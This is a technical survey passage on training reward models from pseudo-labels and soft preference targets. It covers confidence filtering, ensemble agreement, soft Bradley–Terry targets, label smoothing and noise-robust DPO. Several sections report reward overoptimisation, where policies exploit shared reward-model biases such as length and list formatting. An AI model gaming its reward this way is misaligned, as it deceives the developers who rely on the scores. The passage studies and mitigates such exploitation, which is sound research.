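| Agreement only | 86.7% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Confidence only | 85.9% | 87.8% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Both | 87.3% | 89.3% | 85.5% | 87.4% |

Agreement alone didn't help. One likely reason is that a low standard deviation doesn't require the models to favor either item strongly. Three models that each predict about 0.5 agree almost perfectly, but their label is close to random. Applying both tests together raised average accuracy by 2 points. Liu and colleagues report improvements of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% for the three datasets, but their table shows gains of 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 points.

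The agreement test is also partly a confidence test, because probabilities bunch together near 1. If three models have margins of −1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation of their probabilities is 0.19. With margins of 3, 4 and 5, which are just as far apart, it is 0.017.

At high confidence, it can become redundant. If three probabilities have a mean m above 2/3, their standard deviation can't exceed √2·(1 − m), a limit they reach when two are exactly 1. At a mean of 0.95, the limit is 0.071. The settings for the hand tasks with IQL, a mean above 0.95 and a standard deviation below 0.08, therefore make the second test useless. With CQL, where the limit on the standard deviation is 0.05, it can reject only pairs with a mean between 0.95 and 0.965. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by two instead of three, makes the range slightly wider.)

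At the 0.85 confidence threshold used for movement tasks, the agreement test can reject more pairs. On a walking dataset with CQL, tightening the test's limit from 0.08 to 0.05 raised the score from 72.4 to 78.4. But the score was 77.4 with no pseudo-labels, and the two settings with a 0.95 confidence threshold scored 70.3 and 70.6. On the expert pen dataset, one setting scored 130.6 and the other three ranged from 122.9 to 127.0, compared with 128.1 without pseudo-labels. On both datasets, three of the four settings did worse than ignoring the unlabeled pairs. The main results use the best setting in each case, so they probably overstate what a developer would gain without tuning the thresholds.

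### What the error bound leaves out

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for filtering. Let η be the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and let Ω be the largest loss that any pair can have. If L̂ is the average loss computed with the pseudo-labels and L̂′ is the average loss with the true labels, then

|L̂ − L̂′| ≤ ηΩ.

The proof is that correct pseudo-labels contribute nothing to the difference, and each wrong one contributes at most Ω. The resulting bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs is the sum of the training loss, ηΩ, a term for the model's flexibility and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

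Liu and colleagues argue that filtering lowers η and, because a confident prediction has a small loss, keeps Ω from becoming too large. The claim about Ω is true only if the loss uses the pseudo-label. When the pseudo-label is wrong, Ω must also cover the loss under the true label, which grows with confidence.

The exact difference is easy to calculate. Suppose the model favors the wrong item by a margin |Δ|. Its loss is −log σ(|Δ|) with the pseudo-label and −log σ(−|Δ|) with the true label. The second minus the first is

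log[σ(|Δ|) / σ(−|Δ|)] = log(e^|Δ|) = |Δ|.

Training on a wrong pseudo-label therefore understates that pair's loss by exactly the margin. A strict cutoff may make wrong labels rarer, but each remaining one understates the loss by more. The table shows the average error in the loss when every kept pair has the confidence in the first column.

| Confidence | Misstatement per wrong label | Average if errors are calibrated | Average if 5% of labels are always wrong |
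|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.277 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.046 | 0.230 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 | 0.345 |

With calibrated errors, raising confidence from 0.8 to 0.999 cuts the average misstatement by a factor of 40, because wrong labels become 200 times rarer and each adds five times as much to the average. If the error rate stays at 5%, the same change makes the average five times larger. A constant error rate is plausible, since a bias toward length can produce wrong labels at any level of confidence. Filtering narrows the gap between the two losses only if the error rate falls faster than the average margin of the wrong labels rises.

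The accuracy figures for LEASE suggest that filtering may not improve this part of the bound. Liu and colleagues treat these figures as measurements of η, which would mean that filtering lowered the error rate from 14.6% to 12.6%. A calibrated ensemble with a threshold of 0.95 would have an error rate of at most 5%. Labels that pass this threshold have a margin of at least 2.94, so they would misstate the loss by at least about 0.126 × 2.94 = 0.37 on average. Without a filter, the misstatement would reach 0.37 only if the wrong labels had an average margin of 2.54, which corresponds to 93% confidence. If most of the wrong labels were on pairs with low confidence, filtering made this part of the bound worse.

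The misstatement measures how misleading the training loss is, not how far a wrong label moves the student. Replacing a true label with a wrong one changes the slope of the loss by exactly 1 at every margin. When a model labels its own pairs, a confident wrong label barely moves it, but the model misses the large correction that the true label would have provided.

The bound also assumes that the training pairs are a random sample from the population on which the model will be judged. A filter that keeps only easy pairs breaks this assumption. Liu and colleagues ignore selection in their proof, saying that it doesn't affect the result. That is correct for ηΩ, which compares two losses on the same pairs, but not for the step from training pairs to new pairs.

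### What unanimity buys

Keeping only the pairs on which the models agree improves the labels more when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 30% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%. They therefore agree on 37% of pairs, and about 7% of those labels are wrong. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, they agree on every pair, and 30% of the labels are still wrong.

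Partial overlap in the models' errors removes much of the benefit of requiring agreement. Suppose three models are each wrong on 30% of pairs. They share the same answer on half of the pairs, with the same 30% error rate, and err independently on the rest. They are then unanimous on 68.5% of pairs, and 24% of those labels are wrong. Adding more models doesn't solve this. Five independent models would be wrong on only 1.4% of their unanimous labels, but five identical ones would still be wrong on 30%.

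Greater coverage can therefore be a bad sign. The three models reject 63% of pairs if their errors are independent, but none if their errors are identical. A developer can't tell from a high rate of agreement alone whether the models are accurate or make the same errors.

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often two reward models for language are both wrong. If each model is wrong on a share e of pairs and the two agree on a share a, both are wrong on a share (a − 1 + 2e)/2. The table applies this formula to their reward models with 770 million parameters, taking e from held-out human comparisons and a from how often two models prefer the same one of two new responses.

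| Task | One model wrong | Agreed labels wrong, if errors were independent | Estimate with different pretraining | Estimate with shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 30.7% | 16.4% | 25% | 28% |
| Helpful dialogue | 31.5% | 17.5% | 27% | 29% |

Requiring two models to agree would remove far fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. Using models with different pretraining helps by only two or three points. The exact values are uncertain because nobody had labeled the new responses, so the estimate combines two sets of pairs. Noise in the human labels also makes the models' errors look more alike than they are. Human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues, so two good models will sometimes both disagree with a questionable label.

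### Why separately trained models share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that reward models share. They trained policies against ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining and looked for large, unwanted changes in the responses. When they trained for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models gave higher scores to responses with these changes, so averaging the scores didn't prevent them.

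Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the human data can lead every model to extrapolate that longer is always better. An agreement test relies on models disagreeing about unfamiliar pairs. They do disagree about some, but where one simple feature predicts the labels, all the models can learn it and extrapolate from it in the same direction.

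Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Their five reward models shared the same pretraining and labels, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The researchers scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. When the policy chose the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses, both methods kept the true reward from falling as the number of responses grew, even with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. In reinforcement learning, the methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

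The difference probably comes mainly from the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgment and added random noise. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and the failures they found involved features such as length and format, which random label noise doesn't reproduce. Neither paper tests agreement as a filter for pseudo-labels, but any bias strong enough to steer a policy trained on the ensemble's average would also affect labels taken from that average.

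More varied models do help. In one comparison, reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model then scored that pick against an ordinary response. The pick scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter model, 87.3% with an average of five models that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an average of five that were pretrained separately. But separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that need less tend to share more between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses one language model with several small output layers, so every member scores responses from the same features.

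Another approach is to train the reward models on different labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses two reward models to select preference pairs, one trained on labels from language models and the other only on comparisons that people had verified. Errors in the language models' labels are then less likely to affect both models, whereas changing only the random seed does not address these errors. The two models can still share biases from pretraining or from the human raters.

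### Repeated judgments from one model

Developers can also measure agreement with a single reward model by sampling several written judgments of each pair, as Wang and colleagues do. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with no human labels beyond those used to train the original language model.

For each pair, the model produces eight critiques, each with a verdict of −1 or 1. The method adds the average verdict to the average of the pseudo-labels the pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. If the earlier pseudo-labels average 0.5 and three of the eight verdicts are 1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and the pseudo-label stays 1. If only two verdicts are 1, the sum is zero and the pair gives no training signal. When the sum isn't zero, reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the pseudo-label and penalizes those that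 don't. Matching verdicts whose critiques most resemble the others get a small bonus.

This rule is much less strict than the one in LEASE. It drops a pair only when the two averages cancel exactly, so a narrow majority usually gets a full hard label. The record of past labels makes the training target more stable, but it can preserve an early mistake.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with majority voting and with reinforcement learning on human labels. The scores are averages over five reward-model benchmarks.

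| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Vote combined with past labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Full method, with the bonus for similar critiques | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Adding past labels improved on the plain vote by 0.8 and 0.5 points. The full method also outperformed training on human labels, but part of that lead came from the critique bonus, which the human-label runs didn't have. Without the bonus, the pseudo-labels did slightly better than human labels for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one.

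These gains show that repeated judgments can be useful, but agreement among them is different from agreement among separate models. All eight verdicts come from the same weights, so their agreement, like a confidence score, shows how certain the model is of its answer. A model biased toward longer responses will favor them in most of its samples. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work warning of "spurious consensus" in majority voting when the sampled answers are highly correlated. Past labels only partly address this problem, because they come from earlier versions of the same model.

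### Agreement on the five invented pairs

The LEASE thresholds for movement tasks are a mean confidence above 0.85 and a standard deviation below 0.05. With these thresholds, the filter keeps example pairs A and D and drops C and E for low confidence. B passes the confidence test at 0.86, but the filter drops it because its standard deviation is 0.184. B's label is wrong, and a confidence cutoff of 0.8 or 0.85 alone would keep it. One of the two labels the filter keeps is wrong, compared with two of the three kept by a confidence cutoff of 0.8 alone.

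Whether B is kept depends on how agreement is defined. All three models favor the first item, so a rule that required only a unanimous choice would keep the wrong label. The same rule would drop E, whose label is correct.

D passes every version of the test because its three predictions are as close together as those for A. More models with the same bias toward length would agree just as closely. The ensemble would expose the error only if a member had learned something different about length, for instance from comparisons in which the shorter response was often better.

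## Keeping most pairs and training on soft Bradley–Terry targets

A confidence cutoff of 0.8 discards a pair at 0.79 and gives a pair at 0.81 the same hard label as a pair at 0.99. With soft targets, the developer keeps all or most pairs and trains the student toward the teacher's probability, p. The pairs at 0.79 and 0.81 then have target margins of 1.32 and 1.45, so a small difference in confidence makes a small difference in training.

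Soft targets also preserve the strength of a preference, whereas a hard label turns a near-tie at 0.55 into a certainty. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) argues that hard labels make errors accumulate faster because they omit the teacher's uncertainty. For image classifiers, *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) cites earlier work in which training on all of the teacher's probabilities beat training on only its top choice, and says that soft labels reduce overfitting to wrong labels.

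Suppose the teacher is calibrated, so the first item is better with probability p. If someone revealed the true label, the slope of the loss would be σ(Δ) − 1 with probability p and σ(Δ) with probability 1 − p, which averages to σ(Δ) − p. A soft target gives exactly this average slope. A hard label for the first item gives σ(Δ) − 1, which pushes too hard toward that item by 1 − p. The excess is 0.45 for a pair at 0.55 and 0.01 for a pair at 0.99. A confidence cutoff limits the excess by discarding the pairs where it is largest, whereas a soft target removes it from every pair. But if the teacher is overconfident, a student trained on its soft targets learns the same overconfidence.

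Some preference pairs have no single true label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, to reproduce their disagreement rather than remove it as noise.

### When the target is the model's own probability

When q is the model's own σ(Δ), the slope w·(σ(Δ) − q) is zero for every pair, regardless of its weight or whether the model ranks it correctly. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers. The current parameters already minimize the loss on their own soft labels, so training may never change them.

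If the developer computes the labels once and then freezes them, the slope is zero only at the start. As the human-labeled pairs move the student, the frozen labels pull it back, most strongly on pairs where the teacher's label is closest to a tie. When a pair's margin has moved by a small amount δ, the loss on that pair has risen by about ½·p(1−p)·δ², which is 0.125·δ² for an exact tie and 0.005·δ² for a pair at 0.99.

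Another option is to let the gradient flow through the target as well as the prediction. The gradient is then no longer zero, but training this way minimizes entropy, which only makes the model more confident.

### Ways to make the target differ from the prediction

The most direct solution is to use a separate teacher that has information the student lacks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a large language model labels the pairs and a much smaller one is trained on those labels to become the reward model. The paper describes this as a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

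An ensemble can also serve as the teacher, with the members' mean probability as the target. If the members then train on that mean, the pushes on their margins sum to zero. In the invented pair B, where the predictions are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, the two confident models get a push of 0.13 toward the second item and the third gets a push of 0.26 toward the first. The members converge on their shared answer, which is wrong, and lose the disagreement that could have exposed the error.

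A freshly initialized student starts near 0.5 on every pair, so a soft target p initially pushes its prediction with strength p − 0.5. A pair at 0.99 pushes almost five times as hard as a pair at 0.6, so confident pairs dominate early training even without a confidence cutoff. As with hard labels, a fresh student improves on its teacher only if it fails to reproduce some of the teacher's errors.

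In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more likely the policy makes it than a fixed reference model does, so changing the reference can reset the scores without reinitializing the policy's weights. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) labels new pairs by comparing the current policy with the original model, then uses the current policy as the new reference. This resets the margin between the two responses in every pair to zero, so training on its own labels changes the policy again.

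Teacher and student can also see different versions of a pair, as in Park and colleagues' cropped robot clips. *DeDPO* (2026), a method for image generators, alters the input separately for the label and for the student, which requires two extra passes through the model per input. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* labels the original prompt and creates a second version by translating it into another language and back. The new wording should shift the predicted probability without reversing the preference, and the paper includes a measure of how often the preferred response stays the same.

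The last option, sharpening, makes the target more extreme than the prediction. *Dual-Decoder Consistency via Pseudo-Labels Guided Data Augmentation for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) gives the two-class formula, with a temperature T below 1:

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T)).

For preference pairs this simplifies to q = σ(Δ/T), so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the target margin. As T approaches zero, the target becomes a hard label. For a model that labels its own pairs, the table compares the push from a hard label with that from a target sharpened at T = 0.5.

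| Model's probability | Push from a hard label | Sharpened target | Push from the sharpened target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

Hard labels produce the largest updates on near-ties, while sharpened targets produce the largest updates when the predicted preference probability is about 0.75 and none on exact ties. But sharpening adds no information about which item is better, and repeating it every round eventually drives predictions for all pairs except exact ties toward certainty.

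### Soft targets and hard labels weighted by confidence

A developer who wants doubtful pairs to count for less can also keep the hard label and lower its weight. A natural choice is w = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a tie and 1 for a certainty. At a student probability of 0.5, this gives the same push as a soft target. The two methods then diverge, and an identity shows why. With p as the probability of the predicted winner and Δ as the margin in its favor, the soft loss equals

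(2p−1)·[−log σ(Δ)] + (1−p)·[−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)].

The first part is the hard-label loss with weight 2p − 1. The second part is smallest when Δ = 0, so it pulls the pair toward a tie. A soft target of 0.8 is therefore equivalent to a hard label with weight 0.6 plus a tie label with weight 0.4.

The table shows the effect when the teacher gives the first item a probability of 0.6. Positive numbers are pushes toward the first item.

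| Student's probability for the first item | Hard label | Hard label with weight 0.2 | Soft target of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.30 |

If the second item is truly better, a student that gives the first a 0.1 probability of being better is right, and the soft target pushes it the wrong way almost three times as hard as the weighted label does. If the first item is truly better, a student at 0.9 is right, but the soft target lowers that probability even though the teacher ranks the pair correctly. The weighted label does less harm in both cases, but it always pushes the probability toward 1, so a student that trains long enough can still end up close to 1 on a near-tie.

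The better choice depends on what the 0.6 means, which the probability alone doesn't show. If people really are split 60/40, it is the right target and should get full weight. If it instead reflects the teacher's inability to predict which response people prefer, the label is weak evidence and should have little influence on a student that has learned more.

### STRAPPER and the similarity trap

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) applies soft labels to robotics. Like Park and colleagues' method, it builds on PEBBLE, but it trains a student on the probabilities that a teacher computes from slightly altered versions of the segments. Each student then becomes the next teacher.

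Kang and colleagues argue that this kind of consistency training often fails for preferences because a small change to a segment can reverse the label. They call this the similarity trap. In their example, one car drives straight and avoids pedestrians. A second drives almost identically but fails to avoid a pedestrian, and a third drives crookedly but safely. A person prefers the first car to the third, but the third to the second. The two comparisons look nearly the same but have opposite labels, so a model trained to treat similar pairs alike can't get both right with confidence. Cropping can cause the same problem if it removes the moment that decided the label.

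Soft labels can also teach the student false ties. When a half-trained teacher compares the safe drive with the almost identical but fatal one, it tends to give a probability near 0.5 because it misses the one step that matters. The student learns from this label and carries the error into the next round. A confidence cutoff would have dropped the pair.

Kang and colleagues respond with peer regularization. Let ℓ(Δ, q) be the loss of a pair with margin Δ and target q. Their full loss is

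average of ℓ(Δᵢ, qᵢ) − average of ℓ(Δᵢ, qⱼ),

where i and j are pairs drawn independently from the labeled and pseudo-labeled data. The label of an unrelated pair contains no information about pair i, so the second term penalizes the student for fitting it.

The slope shows what this does. The ordinary term contributes σ(Δᵢ) − qᵢ. The peer term contributes −(σ(Δᵢ) − q̄), where q̄ is the average label in the data. Together they give

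q̄ − qᵢ.

The student's own prediction has canceled out. If the order of the items is random, q̄ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5 − qᵢ, so a soft label of 0.6 pushes the margin up indefinitely with a constant strength of 0.1. This agrees with a theorem cited by Kang and colleagues that the model can't give both segments a positive probability of winning at the optimum. The cancellation also removes the zero gradient, since a model that trains on its own label of 0.6 still gets a push of 0.1.

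The drawback is that the label's strength now affects only the speed of training and no longer the final margin. An exact tie has no effect, while the prediction for a pair labeled 0.51 drifts toward certainty even if the teacher's slight preference is wrong. Kang and colleagues expect decisive labels for near-identical segments to be closer to the truth, but this holds only if the teacher has identified which segment contains the mistake.

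Their experiments use a scripted teacher and three runs per task. They first added four established methods to PEBBLE: thresholded hard pseudo-labels and three kinds of consistency training, which multiplied the robot's state by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. On two walking tasks, all four methods improved on PEBBLE, and consistency training matched or beat hard pseudo-labels. But consistency training performed poorly on two robot-arm tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, because small differences matter more when a robot has to handle objects precisely.

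Peer regularization helped where this explanation predicts it would. On four robot-arm tasks, STRAPPER matched or outperformed the baselines, including Park and colleagues' method. On the walking tasks, peer regularization lowered performance, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it did so by reducing exploration.

The noisy-label experiments used only one walking task, Walker-walk. The simulated annotators chose at random between segments of similar value, gave more weight to recent steps, made occasional mistakes, skipped queries or declared ties. STRAPPER was more stable than PEBBLE and three of the semi-supervised methods as the noise increased, and it performed better with few labels even at high noise. Having fewer labels hurt PEBBLE's performance more than having noisier ones.

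The slope predicts resistance to random noise. If someone flips a random share ε of the labels, the average slope becomes (1 − 2ε)·(0.5 − q), which is smaller but has the same sign. Peer regularization comes from a 2020 method by Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo for learning from noisy labels without knowing the noise rate. Kang and colleagues argue that it suits the similarity trap because the trap produces errors that don't depend on the data. That is doubtful, since they also say the errors fall on near-identical segments.

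These experiments don't isolate the value of soft labels, because the methods differ in other ways too. Kang and colleagues mention a confidence threshold that drops a large share of unlabeled pairs, so even this method may not have kept most of them.

### Geometric averaging for language-model policies

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tests soft labels in DPO, where the trained model is both the scorer and the policy. The simplest version, conservative DPO, uses the soft loss with the label p as the target. According to the paper, the drawback is that this pulls the two responses' scores together when p is near 0.5, although two equally good responses give no reason to change the policy.

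Its alternative replaces the likelihood of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both likelihoods, in which the preferred response has exponent p and the other has 1 − p. For the rejected response, the exponents are reversed. After simplification, the loss for a pair is

−log σ((2p−1)·Δ),

and the push toward the preferred response is (2p−1)·(1 − σ((2p−1)·Δ)). At p = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at p = 0.5 the pair has no effect. For the 0.6 label in the earlier table, the push falls only from 0.12 to 0.08 as the student's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Geometric averaging thus behaves much like a weighted hard label, and near a tie it is almost identical to peer regularization.

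To make up for the smaller updates, the paper raises β, the factor that scales DPO's margins. The best setting on a planning task was 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO. With these settings, pairs with p above about 0.67 count for more at the start of training than in ordinary DPO, and pairs with lower p count for less. The paper calls this implicit filtering.

In the experiments, a small PaLM 2 model was fine-tuned on labels from a large one. The binary labels came from the same probabilities as the soft labels, to make the comparison fair. The table gives the share of the small model's responses that the judge preferred to the large model's. The last two rows use versions of the planning data with more low-confidence labels.

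| Task | Binary labels (DPO) | Soft targets (conservative DPO) | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Planning, labels of 0.8 or more removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Planning, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

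Geometric averaging scored highest on all six, beating binary labels by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Plain soft targets did worse than binary labels on five of the six, and the gap was largest where doubtful labels were common. However, the model that labeled the training data also judged the responses, and each setting had only one run.

The same paper found that conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the labeler preferred. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% on pairs that included a GPT-4 response. The paper describes this as a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 actions, soft targets fitted the data accurately, but the resulting policy still favored a low-reward action that was common in the data. Binary labels exaggerated the reward differences, which moved the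 policy to better actions. This drawback of soft targets matters much less for a reward model, because it is meant to predict preferences and a developer can scale up its scores afterward.

Geometric averaging also works when the labels are the policy's own probabilities. An ordinary soft-label loss would have zero gradient with these labels, but the geometric loss does not. On the planning task, geometric averaging clearly improved the policy, whereas DPO with the same labels rounded to 0 or 1 made it worse.

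Kim and colleagues also keep every self-labeled pair, but they use hard labels for most of them and apply label smoothing only to a fixed percentage with the lowest confidence. To judge confidence, they exaggerate the difference between the current policy and its reference, which approximates a more strongly trained model without extra computation. Starting from 2,000 labeled pairs (3.3% of the dataset), the full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 7.58% to 15.39%.

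### Soft and clamped labels from AI feedback

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways to get a soft label when the teacher is a prompted language model: averaging repeated verdicts, asking for a numerical score, and reading the probabilities of the words that stand for each answer.

Lee and colleagues derive labels such as 0.6 and 0.4 from the word probabilities. They ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, because language models often favor a response for its position. If a model gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the average is 0.5, whereas a hard label from a single query would have recorded a confident preference. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for training on human labels. This supports AI labels in general but doesn't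 isolate the effect of making them soft.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) compared soft labels with hard ones and found that soft labels gave much better results. A language model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle drawn at random from 16. Its probabilities became the targets for about 183,000 pairs. Anthropic suspected that soft labels did better because these probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

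Calibration broke down when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The model usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

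If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping to 40–60% gives nearly every pair a target of 0.4 or 0.6, and so a target margin of 0.41. The label still shows which response won but no longer how clearly, much as in label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The benefit must therefore come from keeping margins small, so this result is not evidence that the strength of a preference matters. The paper also describes these comparisons as qualitative and gives no scores for them.

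### Soft and hard targets in reward-model training

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either the fraction of annotators who preferred each response or the majority's choice. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two preference benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so lower is better.

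| Training data | Test | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Brier score, soft | Brier score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels had higher accuracy and better Brier scores in the same three of the four comparisons. With a third dataset, PersonalLLM, accuracy on PPE-P was almost equal (59.2% with soft labels and 59.5% with hard), but the average loss was 0.73 with soft labels and 1.25 with hard ones, so hard labels harmed calibration more than ranking.

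Soft labels also produced smaller margins. Reward models trained on soft and hard labels were about equally good at picking the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning the policy trained with the hard-label model quickly got worse as it exploited errors in the scores. Small margins hurt conservative DPO because they limit how far the policy moves. Here a separate reinforcement learning step moves the policy, and small margins give it less to exploit. However, these soft labels record real disagreement among annotators, so the results may not carry over to a teacher whose 0.6 only reflects its own uncertainty.

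*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) also gets its soft labels from a model, but it rates language models rather than single responses. It fits a scaling factor that turns differences in a judge model's scores into calibrated probabilities, then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to those probabilities. These ratings were closer to human ratings than ones fitted to hard labels at every annotation budget, and the advantage was largest when there was little data.

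Hard labels did better in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which scores single steps of a solution instead of pairs. Its soft label for a step is the fraction of eight attempted continuations that reach the right answer. Soft and hard labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were substantially better after filtering to 1.5 million. A mathematical step is either correct or not, so a label of about 0.6 on a correct step reflects failed continuations and the small number of attempts, not real disagreement about the step.

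## Smoothing or flipping the labels that are probably wrong

Cutoffs, agreement tests and soft targets are all applied to each pair separately. If a developer knows only that a share ε of the labels is wrong, say 20%, and not which ones, they can build ε into the training target or the loss to limit each label's influence. If a trained model confidently predicts the opposite of some labels, the developer can reverse those labels and keep the pairs. A preference label has only two possible values, so a label known to be wrong is as informative as a correct one.

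Researchers developed these methods mainly for human labels. Smoothing also works on pseudo-labels, but flipping needs a model whose prediction differs from the label, and a model's prediction always matches a label it has just produced.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a person prefers the first item with probability p, and each recorded label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. The label favors the first item if the person preferred it and the label survived, or if the person preferred the second item and the label flipped. The probability of observing a preference for the first item is therefore

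(1−ε)·p + ε·(1−p) = (1−2ε)·p + ε.

The observed probability minus 0.5 equals (1−2ε)·(p − 0.5). As long as ε is below 0.5, the observed probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true one, so the two items keep their order. But the margin shrinks, and large margins shrink most. The table uses ε = 0.2.

| True probability | Observed probability | True margin | Observed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
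| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Christiano and colleagues' formula for raters who sometimes answer at random is the case ε = 0.05.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of ε for human labels. If two people err independently at the same rate, they agree on a share a = (1−ε)² + ε² of pairs, so ε = (1 − √(2a−1))/2. The 60–75% agreement that Coste and colleagues mention would mean that 15–28% of labels are wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts real differences of opinion as errors.

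The formula also assumes that errors are random, with the same ε for every pair. Otherwise, an average error rate below 0.5 doesn't guarantee the correct order of the two responses. Suppose labels are wrong on 20% of pairs overall, but on 90% of the pairs in which the longer response is worse. For one of those pairs with p = 0.9, the observed probability is 0.18, which reverses the order.

### Label smoothing and its cap on the margin

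Label smoothing sets the target for the labeled item to 1−ε, so the largest margin that the student can learn is

Δ = ln((1−ε)/ε).

This is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4. Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, originally used this fixed target.

Smoothing subtracts ε from the push toward the labeled item in every pair, whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the student gives the better item a probability of 0.9. Smoothing then reduces a correct label's push from 0.1 to zero, but reduces a wrong label's push toward the worse item only from 0.9 to 0.8.

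Smoothing also doesn't undo the effect of random flips. Averaged over many pairs, it changes the labels exactly as another round of flips at rate ε would. With ε = 0.2, flips turn a true probability of 0.9 into 0.74, and smoothing the flipped labels turns 0.74 into 0.64, which corresponds to a margin of 0.59. Smoothing helps because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels, and smoothing keeps the margin on those labels from growing past the cap.

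### Losses that correct for the noise

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that does undo the flips on average. If the label favors the first item, the loss is

[−(1−ε)·log σ(Δ) + ε·log σ(−Δ)] / (1−2ε).

Smoothing adds the loss of the opposite label, with weight ε, while robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts it. The result is equivalent to giving the item labeled as better a target of (1−ε)/(1−2ε), which is greater than 1. With ε = 0.2, that item gets a target of 4/3 and the other gets −1/3. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the item that is actually better has an average target of 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, the same as with clean labels. The loss also works for reward models.

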